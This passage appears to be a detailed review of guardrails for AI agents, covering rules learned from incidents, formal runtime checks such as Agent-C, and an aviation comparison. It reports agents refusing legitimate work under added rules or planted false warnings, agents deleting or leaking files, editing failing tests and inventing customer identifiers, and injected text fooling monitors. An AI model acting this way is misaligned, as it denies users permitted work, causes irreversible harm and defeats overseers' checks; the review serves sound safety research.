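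The code agent often could not repair the damage it caused. It deleted sensitive files in eight tasks and posted sensitive files online in 25. AIR detected all of these incidents but could undo none of them, so Xiao and colleagues counted it as a success if the new rule prevented the next incident. When GPT-5 wrote the remedies, it sometimes told the agent to "restore deleted file", which the agent had no way to do. At PocketOS, AIR would have started its check after the volume was gone.

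AIR also slows the agent down when nothing is wrong. Safe household tasks took 44% longer with it and safe browser tasks 40% longer.

### Rules that stop good work

A rule written after one accident can easily be too broad. Dai and Wang (2026) tried to avoid this in *AgentGuard* by writing each rule in five parts. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug but instead changes the failing test so that it passes. Their rule would specify a trigger (the task is to fix the code, and a test exposes the bug), a ban (don't change the test), an exception (unless the task asks for a corrected test), an alternative (fix the code and run the test again) and the stage of work at which the rule applies.

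They applied this to 461 recorded failures of coding agents and merged the results into 15 rules. Then they gave Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 tasks they had not used to write the rules. Each task had several steps, one with a planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did every task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
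|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task or inventing a result | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| The agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| The agent refused or dropped legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| The agent did everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules helped overall, although they made the agent refuse legitimate work in about one run in five. It often handled the planted problem and then abandoned safe steps it could still have done. In 33 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the rules. This is unsurprising, because AgentGuard only gives the agent instructions and doesn't block any action. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

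Learning only from harmful actions pushes a guardrail towards refusing more, because the record contains no examples of mistaken refusals. *Membrane* (2026) describes a guard with a memory in which each entry pairs a description of harmful requests with a description of harmless ones that resemble them. The guard updates an entry both when it lets a harmful request through and when it refuses a similar harmless one.

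### How many reports make a rule

Users of a real product report only some of its mistakes, and some of their reports are wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Google, deals with both problems. It leaves the underlying guardrail model unchanged and gives it a memory of rules. These can be rules for allowing as well as refusing, because users report false blocks as well as missed hazards.

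After each day of use, a stronger language model turns that day's reports into *broad rules*. One such rule allowed people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. Broad rules go wrong where similar cases need different answers, so LiSA also groups similar reports and looks for groups with conflicting answers. For those groups, it writes *local rules* that distinguish the cases. In one example, it was fine to mention that a man had attended a public lecture, but not that he had gone to a meeting of a fringe group.

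A broad rule takes effect only after it passes a *confidence gate*. LiSA counts the reports that support the rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. It starts by treating every possible accuracy of the rule, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After the reports, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA then takes a low quantile δ of this curve as its confidence in the rule. With δ = 10%, there is a 90% chance that the rule's true accuracy is above the confidence figure. If no report contradicts the rule, the formula becomes simple:

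confidence = δ^(1/(s + 1))

The 10% column below is an illustration. Kim and colleagues use 5%.

| Supporting reports, none against | Confidence with δ = 10% | Confidence with δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 28 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

In the illustration, a rule needs 21 supporting reports to pass a threshold of 0.9. The gate exists to distinguish a rule with 21 supporting reports from a rule with one, since plain accuracy would be 100% for both. Kim and colleagues chose a much lower threshold of 0.55. Four supporting reports give a confidence of 0.549, so the fifth activates the rule. The rule needs about seven supporting reports if one report contradicts it.

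Kim and colleagues prove that a rule passing the gate has an expected error rate of at most 1 minus the threshold, plus δ. At their settings this bound is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, no better than a coin toss. A rule with five supporting reports and none against has a lower expected error rate of one in seven.

LiSA may also count reports that have little to do with a rule as support for it. It puts all of a day's reports into one group, asks for up to three rules, and credits each rule with every report in the group that calls for the same answer. Suppose users report ten mistakes on ten different subjects in one day, and the guardrail should have refused in nine of them. A rule against sharing medical records would then start with nine reports in support and one against, and would pass the gate on its first day, though only one report was about medical records.

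### What the gate achieved

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, on two benchmarks about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The guardrail received corrections only for requests it had misjudged. After each day, they tested it on cases it had never learned from and scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "refuse" and one for "allow". Each F1 score combines the share of the guardrail's uses of that answer that were correct with the share of cases requiring that answer that it identified.

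To see what false reports do, they flipped the correct answer in 10% or 20% of the reports. These are the final scores with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, as the guardrail:

| Guardrail | No false reports | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looks up similar past reports | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only, no gate | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
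| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules work well on their own when reports are accurate, but with 20% false reports they did slightly worse than looking up old cases. A false report that becomes a general rule affects many later decisions, while one kept as a single example affects only similar cases.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA with one part removed at a time and found that the gate matters most when some reports are false. With 20% false reports, removing it lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, and a gate that used plain accuracy scored 0.883. With accurate reports, removing the gate lowered the score only from 0.962 to 0.959, though the results varied more from run to run. Removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931. The score also depends on which model writes the rules, and having Flash-Lite do that job as well lowered the score with accurate reports from 0.962 to 0.915.

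Macro-F1 counts a missed hazard and a false block as similar mistakes, which suits a guardrail that has to be helpful and careful. It is less useful for checking a safety floor, because a guardrail can raise its score while missing more hazards. The guardrail model can also classify a retrieved rule as inapplicable, so even a rule with strong support doesn't guarantee a refusal.

### Waiting costs more for refusals

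A gate that avoids overreacting to one report also delays refusals that customers need. Holding back a permission makes users put up with a false block for longer, whereas holding back a refusal may let the guardrail go on approving a harmful action. At Kim and colleagues' settings, a rule built only from reports about one hazard takes effect after the fifth report. If users report one incident in five, about 25 incidents will have happened by then. At a threshold of 0.9 in the illustration, there will have been about 105 incidents.

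The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for refusals. With δ = 10%, a refusal would take effect after one report at a threshold of 0.3, while a permission would need 21 reports at a threshold of 0.9. LiSA has separate settings for the two, but Kim and colleagues left both at 0.55. They say they haven't shown that different thresholds control the balance between missed hazards and false blocks. In their simulations, most surviving rules soon had so much support that the threshold made little difference.

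A low threshold for refusals would also bring back the problem that the gate solves, because one mistaken or malicious report could block a legitimate action for everybody. Whether a false block is worse than a missed one depends on the action. One report is enough for "an agent deleted a production volume", since a false block only adds a confirmation message. It is probably not enough for "an agent shared a colleague's calendar".

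Local rules don't have to pass the gate. LiSA can create one from a single report of a missed hazard and a single report of a false block, so it can react quickly to a hazard that closely resembles a case users have reported as a false block. It has no rule for an unfamiliar hazard until the broad rule takes effect.

### Learning after every task

The system in *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates its rules after every task, without waiting for evidence to build up. It rewrites the agent's safety instructions, stored lessons and permissions for risky actions. After 512 tasks, it also retrains a separate guard model on that model's past verdicts, penalizing it more for missing a hazard than for blocking something safe.

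The system ran on a stream of 1,024 tasks, many of which contained an attack on the agent. Each task appeared once, so the system could apply a lesson only to later, different tasks.

| Agent (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| SafeCoEvo's starting rules and guard, never updated | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Rules updated after every task | 18.0% | 75.2% |
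| Rules updated and guard retrained | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Learning made the agent both safer and more useful, so the safety gain can't have come only from refusing more. On 300 test tasks outside the stream, the best version had an unsafe outcome in 5.7% of cases.

That is a large improvement on 75%, but about one task in 18 still had an unsafe outcome, after roughly 140 unsafe outcomes during learning. The conditions were also favourable, because the system received feedback after every task on whether the outcome had been safe. A company gets that information late and only for some tasks.

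### A guardrail that retrains itself in production

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail that reads the requests and answers of its customers' chatbots and labels them harmful or harmless. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report on a system that has updated this guardrail since April 2026. It handles new ways of disguising a harmful request, and new kinds of harmful content. An update goes as follows:

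1. Sangfor's security team confirms the threat and supplies at least 30 examples.
2. A group of language models writes about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones closely resemble the harmful ones.
3. A program checks the examples and keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easy ones.
4. The program retrains the guardrail from its base model on everything saved so far. It releases the new version if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and it has lost no more than five points on any earlier threat.

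An update now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's engineers used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples, and then handed it to the security team.

Ming and colleagues found that the old guardrail could miss many harmful requests or block many harmless ones when it faced a new threat. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. When requests used role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The updated guardrail caught about 98% or more of the harmful requests in both cases and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

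These are good results for a filter, but they don't guarantee a minimum level of protection. The guardrail still misses one or two harmful requests in a hundred, and the release rule allows an update to weaken protection against an old threat by up to five points. Because every version starts again from the base model, Sangfor can at least discard a bad one completely.

Customers are sometimes the first to encounter a failure. Ming and colleagues mention a case in which the guardrail let gambling requests through and a bank reported them. But the security team also collects examples from its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums, so Sangfor can learn about some threats before a customer meets them. For a company that learns from failures, collecting these examples is the easiest way to improve.

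Sangfor could also automate the first step, in which a person confirms the threat, but Ming and colleagues deliberately keep the human confirmation because it makes the system hard to poison with false examples. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a check at a different point. Its system stores what it learns as small programs, which are independently audited.

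### Turning caution against the agent

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail causes, points out that an attacker who can't get a harmful answer may still be able to make the system refuse ordinary requests. For a company whose agent processes orders, that could be as damaging as a leak.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Charles Xiao (2026), who was not involved in AIR, tested how easily this happens with agents that read documents and act on them. He placed a made-up warning in material that any outsider could have supplied and left the company's official records clean. The agents should have checked the records and carried on. He ran 51 tasks with each of three models, first with their normal instructions and then with an added instruction to put caution first.

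| Model | Tasks stopped by a false warning, normal instructions | Tasks stopped, "caution first" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the same tasks without a warning under either set of instructions. A company that tested only ordinary work would therefore have found no drawback to the cautious version.

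The wording of a restriction also affected whether agents stopped. In a small test with seven tasks, one model stopped every time when a genuine legal restriction came with strong warning language, but never when the document stated the same restriction as plain facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and the pattern was inconsistent in a second setting. Still, the results suggest that some of the agents' caution is a reaction to alarming words.

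Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records or against the content itself before giving up. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised completion from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4 and from 13% to 100% for Gemini. The gains were smaller on tasks about publishing documents. The check also needs records that the attacker can't change, and the agents still sometimes disclosed material that really was confidential.

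The caution in these experiments came from an instruction. Xiao didn't test agents that write their own rules, where the danger is probably greater. An agent that believes a false warning loses one task, but a system that turns the warning into a rule may refuse the same work for every customer until someone notices. LiSA's test with false reports doesn't settle this, because Kim and colleagues flipped answers at random, but people can also agree to file the same false report. The gate can't distinguish five people who do this from five honest customers.

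Removing a bad rule can be harder than blocking it once. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers on agents that change through experience. They found plenty of work on keeping bad lessons out and containing their immediate effects, but little on repairing what a system has since built on them. They also stress that a lesson can be right where the agent learned it but unsafe when the system applies it more widely.

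### Rules that outlive their reason

Learned rules also accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 mistakes that AI agents made over about six weeks while managing his job applications, language study and paperwork. He responded to 23 of them with a written rule and to 38 with code, such as a program that inspects each command before it runs. He corrected the rest directly. The rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in under three weeks. He cut them by a third, but they began growing again.

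The code's check for dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that only quoted one, and it made the same mistake again weeks later. The code also missed a command that destroys unsaved work when the command had an extra option in the middle.

To find out which rules he still needed, he recreated five of the old situations and ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without. The agent declined one task altogether. In three of the other four, it didn't repeat the mistake even without the fix. In the last, it left outdated counts in documents in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. An older model overestimated how long its work would take just as often with a written rule about such estimates as without one.

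Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting which model made each rule necessary and testing the rule again after an upgrade. This makes sense for a rule about punctuation, but removing a check on a destructive command requires much more evidence. Across six runs, the new model never tried the command that had once wiped out his notes, but six clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. He points out that because the agent never reached the command, the test doesn't show whether the check is still necessary. His 30 runs cost about $3.55, so 300 runs of that one situation would cost around $35 and, if all were clean, would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Keeping the check means it will occasionally block a harmless command.

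## Rules fixed before an AI agent acts

A shop can set rules for an AI agent before any accident happens, because its staff manual already contains rules such as checking who a customer is before discussing an order. The shop can paste the manual into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow it, just as Claude Code did not always follow AgentGuard's rules. Developers can instead turn each rule into a logical formula and have a separate program check every action against it.

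*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system of this kind for agents that act through a fixed list of *tools*, functions such as "look up an order" or "return items". Agent-C keeps a *trace*, a log of every tool call with its inputs and output, so a rule can cover the order of calls as well as a single call.

### From a staff manual to a formula

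The developer writes each rule in a small language with words such as "before" and "after". Slightly simplified, one rule for a retail agent looks like this:

before( get_order_details(order), find_user_id_by_email(email) → user, user was found and owner(order) = user )

The agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up a customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The tool's developers supply a read-only function that gets the name of the order's owner from the shop's records.

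Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Writing t for a position in the trace, the rule becomes:

∀t: tool(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(t′) ≠ "not found" ∧ output(t′) = owner(order)

For every position where the agent opens an order, there must be an earlier position where it looked up that order's owner.

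Some rules can be checked using only the shop's records. Refunds in the retail setting must go to the original payment method or a gift card, so the rule for the return tool compares the payment method in the agent's call with the one on the order. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions forbade this. With Agent-C, the model refused and transferred the customer to a person.

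### One tool call, step by step

Sofia Li, a simulated customer, wants to return a digital camera and gives her order number. An agent with DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against written policies, opened the order at once and disclosed its details. Agent-C handles the same request as follows:

1. The model generates a call to get_order_details with Sofia's order number. The call does not run yet.
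2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner in the shop's records.
3. It adds the call to the trace, which is otherwise empty, and passes the trace and the formula to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. They can't, because the formula requires an earlier lookup and nothing the agent does later can put one there.
4. Agent-C discards the call and the model generates again, with a penalty on repeating the rejected choice. This time it looks up the customer first.
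5. The lookup returns Sofia's user ID. The model proposes get_order_details again, the owner matches, Z3 finds no conflict, and the call runs.

If Sofia had given somebody else's order number, the owner would not have matched and Agent-C would have rejected the call in step 5.

Agent-C runs a call only if Z3 confirms within two minutes that it follows the rules. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C puts an error message into the model's context and lets the model continue. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it will still follow them after any call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other program changes the shop's records in the meantime.

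Penalizing a rejected choice requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully expose. For their models, Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. This gives the same guarantee, but the agent does slightly worse. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42% of retail tasks within the rules when Agent-C penalized individual choices and 37% when it rejected whole calls.

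### The test results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. They used its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 34 in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in 100% of tasks and reached a harmful goal in 0%. The table compares these results with those of the same agents without Agent-C.

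| Agent | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without | Completed the task within the rules, with | Reached a harmful goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |
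| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

Agent-C roughly doubled the number of tasks the weak model completed and helped the stronger models a little. The figures count only tasks finished without breaking a rule, so they don't show whether customers would get fewer requests done overall. Newer models may break fewer rules without help, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

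The cost is time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it, an increase of 44%.

### What following the rules leaves out

The proof predicts the 100% result, so that result mainly confirms that the software works. The 0% result also depends on the rules covering every harmful goal in the tests, and Kamath and colleagues wrote both the formal rules and the list of harmful actions.

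An agent can follow every rule and still do the job badly. With Agent-C, GPT-5 broke no airline rules but completed only 43% of the tasks. Agent-C checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can open an order properly and still describe it wrongly.

The rule about Sofia's order has a more serious gap. It accepts any email address, so anyone who knows Sofia's can see her orders. The confirmation rules have a similar weakness. Where the policy requires a customer's approval, the agent has a tool that records the approval in the trace. Unless something else checks the conversation, the agent could call this tool without the customer's approval. A confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, like the one Jer Crane wanted from Railway, would close this gap.

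Rules about named tools are less suited to agents that can run any command. A rule about a "delete volume" tool would not have covered the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway's API. Sandboxes, which commercial coding tools use to limit what a command can reach, suit these agents better.

### What a runtime check can guarantee

Checking each action before it happens cannot enforce some rules, however carefully someone writes them. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that decides on each action in advance, cannot undo anything, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. Ray proves that this gate can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, like "the tank never overflows", and the gate can recognise a violating action from what it remembers.

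A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any payment that would exceed the limit. The rules "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" and "check identity before opening an account" also meet them.

A gate that can only allow or block each action can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." When the agent makes a payment, it hasn't broken the rule, because it may still confirm. If it never does, the gate can't take the payment back. If the gate blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A system could enforce the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, because the payment stays reversible until then. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions uses the same idea. Developers can also change the rule to require the confirmation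 before the payment.

Agent-C accepts unenforceable rules, such as "after opening a file, close it". During the run, it checks only that the agent could still comply. If the agent stops with the file open, Agent-C reports the violation by marking the run as ending in an error, but it doesn't prevent it.

Ray's proof also assumes that the gate has correct facts. The gate can read an amount or a recipient exactly, but to enforce "never email personal information to anyone off the approved list", something has to judge whether a text contains personal information. Ray tested 23 models as judges on short descriptions of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacks. When he set their thresholds to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge blocked everything. We can't learn much about the judges from this result, because the method needs at least 19 known attacks to support a 5% limit and Ray set each threshold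 using only half the data, which contained 17 or 18. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges he tested this way.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a gate that used a small model as its judge. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Those 5 would not appear in any recording of the agent without the gate.

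### The history a rule depends on

Rules about the order of events also need a record of those events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules and checked recorded agent runs from three public benchmarks against them. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

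| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks hidden in what the agent reads) | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC (harmless-looking steps that end in harm) | 71.8% of 483 | None in the benchmark |
| R-Judge (mixed records, including bad advice and privacy leaks) | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The errors come mostly from missing history. The software isn't the cause, because three separate programs for checking such rules flagged exactly the same 347 runs on STAC. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have performed just as well. In R-Judge, most of the harm is in what the agent wrote, which the sequence of actions doesn't show.

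A rule did better when the recordings included useful history. Kekatos and colleagues flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared earlier in the account's records, instead of flagging every payment. On GPT-4o's banking runs, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70% of successful attacks.

An attacker can exploit such a rule. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a known payee. The rule then passed 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the planted line from working without changing detection or false alarms. The fix fails if the attacker controls the system that answers the lookup.

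The study replayed recordings, so it could not test how an agent reacts to a blocked action. Ray's five new attacks and the experience of agents that have to finish a task after a refusal both suggest that this reaction matters.

### Safe steps and finished tasks

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and concluded that blocking unsafe actions does not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. They acknowledge that this finding rests on a single study, and they give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

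*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench to test two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with an added verifier. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions. It could reject a proposed action up to three times, after which the system ran the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and ending those episodes instead would have barely changed the results.

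On the retail tasks, the verifier stopped up to 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals. The agent completed about 21% of the tasks with or without it, and the share completed without violations rose from 0% to 0.6%. The verifier helped GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, where that share rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. It also at least doubled the agents' token use. After a rejection, the agents mostly repeated themselves or stalled.

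Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved made-up identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues point out that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the customer or from the model. They propose a program that blocks any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session.

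Agent-C got much better results on the same retail tasks. Even Qwen3-8B completed 42% of them within the rules with Agent-C, compared with 11% without it. One likely reason is that Agent-C makes the model generate a different action straight away and checks actions against the shop's records instead of another model's opinion. But Sah and colleagues also counted more things as violations. Agent-C's rule would stop an agent from opening Sofia's order as John Doe, but it would not stop an agent that guessed a real customer's email address from opening that customer's orders. So some runs that followed Agent-C's rules might fail the audit in *The Verifier Tax*.

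### Getting out of a bad state

Agent-C's proof assumes that a run has followed the rules so far. It therefore doesn't cover a power grid with an overloaded line, which has already broken its safety rule and which an operator may need several actions to fix. A shield computed by backward search can't help either, because its set of failures is defined to include every overloaded state.

In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to bring a simulated grid back from overload. The agent had eight steps and could make up to three proposals at each. The researchers compared several rules for allowing an action, on three situations with seven attempts each.

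| When the gate allows an action | Recoveries in 21 attempts |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| Only if it ends every overload | 0 |
| If the total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 |
| If it overloads no new line | 20 |
| If it overloads no new line and makes no overloaded line worse (SiLR) | 21 |

The strict gate never allowed a recovery, because no single action could end every overload. A gate based on the total overload let the agent take an early action that looked like progress but led to a dead end. If a gate rejects that action, the agent proposes another from the same state and may find a better one.

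The gate that checks only for new overloads did almost as well as SiLR at recovery, but it can let an existing overload get much worse. Suppose an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1. No new line is overloaded and the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line's overload has nearly doubled. In 120 attacks designed around this kind of change, the gate based on total overload allowed 43, the gate that checks for new overloads allowed 11, and SiLR allowed none.

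SiLR tries each action on a copy of the grid simulator and compares every line before and after, which takes at most 30 milliseconds. In practice it lets an overloaded line get about 5% worse with each action, because the agent can only choose among coarse settings, and this could add up to 48% over eight actions.

SiLR doesn't guarantee recovery, since an agent can propose harmless actions that achieve nothing. In a second simulation, of energy use in buildings, it recovered all 15 times with the best models and 10 out of 15 times with Gemma-3-12B. SiLR would also block a recovery that requires briefly overloading another line. Zhou and colleagues looked for such cases among 689 recoverable states with both voltage and overload problems, but every state had a recovery path that SiLR would allow.

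The larger uncertainty is the simulator, which in these tests was also the grid that the agent controlled. On a real grid, an error in the simulator could let a harmful action through, as the wrong inflow figure did for the water tank.

A database agent that stops halfway through restructuring a table faces the same problem as the grid operator. A check that required a fully consistent table after every command would block the repair. SiLR's approach would allow any command that doesn't damage more records or make the damaged ones worse.

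### Who writes the rules

Kamath and colleagues wrote Agent-C's main rules by hand from τ-bench's policy documents. This takes someone who understands both the policy and the notation, and even they can leave gaps like the one in the email rule.

Language models can help write these rules. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract individual policies from documents such as company handbooks and turn them into logical rules. GPT-4o then revises the rules repeatedly, splitting vague ones and merging duplicates, and experts can correct the result. Because some rules may be wrong, ShieldAgent gives each one a weight learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. This reduces false blocks, but an action that breaks a rule with a low weight can still go through, so the rule no longer guarantees a minimum level of safety.

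On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. When Chen and colleagues used it to guide a live agent, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for managing code, and from 68% to 81% on a map site.

Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft Agent-C's rules from the retail policy. An agent running Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and completed 42% of tasks with both the drafted and the handwritten rules. The drafts contained unnecessary checks, which could block safe actions elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues tested the drafts only on ordinary retail tasks, where customers don't look for gaps in the rules.

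A drafted rule can also be valid logic with the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid 96.1% of the time but matched the description only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The benchmark didn't test safety rules, and newer models probably do better. But while software can reject an invalid formula automatically, someone has to compare a valid one with the policy to catch a wrong meaning.

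A rule that can never block anything is an especially bad mistake because the product seems protected and no false block reveals the error. Ray proves that a program can find such rules if the rule language is limited to simple conditions such as spending caps and the order of actions. If the language also allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can do this for every set of rules.

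## Automatic protection in aircraft

Aircraft have long had protective functions that move the controls without a command from the pilot. These functions can save lives, but they can also hurt people directly if they act at the wrong moment. A system on the F-16 fighter has saved pilots who were about to fly into the ground, while a function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

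### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. Decades of crashes had shown the designers what to prevent, but they still had to specify in advance when the system should take over.

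Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital map. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery triggers when that path touches the mapped terrain. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

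A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. If an aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, and the pull-up bends its path upwards with acceleration a, then

height lost in the pull-up = (v² / a) · (1 − cos γ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 100 metres while rolling, then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity offsets about 1 g of that, leaving roughly 39 metres per second squared to bend the path, so the aircraft loses another 137 metres in the pull-up. The recovery therefore has to start about 237 metres above the ground, 2.4 seconds before impact. At 300 metres, Auto GCAS does nothing because the pilot still has time to recover. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it would have to start the recovery at about 680 metres.

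Auto GCAS is a shield with a single fallback action. The pilot can do anything as long as the fallback would still work. Checking one fallback takes much less computation than searching every possible future, but the protection depends on the map's accuracy.

Air Combat Command lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, don't get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project describes a ground collision system with the same ranking (the FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, is the US aviation regulator). Such a system does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that intervening would help.

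Auto GCAS fails open, which is reasonable even for a last line of defence because a false block is a violent pull-up that can disorient the pilot. Pilots who often experience false pull-ups will switch the system off, much as some developers turned off Claude Code's checks. Doing nothing also leaves control with a trained pilot, who usually has a good reason to be flying low. The pilot can override the system too, as Defence Blog notes. Checking that the system is on is a checklist item in one squadron whose pilots spoke to Edwards Air Force Base.

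Before the Air Force installed the system, its testers and NASA flew 141 hours with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At about one recovery every five minutes, the testers must have provoked nearly all of them. Such flights test the recovery thoroughly but are a weak test of false activations, which happen when a pilot is flying close to the ground safely and on purpose. The final flight was a better test of these because it crossed Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, where an overcautious system would keep pulling up.

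Even if there had been no false activations in the 141 hours, the rule of three would only exclude a rate above about one in 47 hours. The Air Force planned another round of production tests before installation, which began in September 2014.

### What the saves prove

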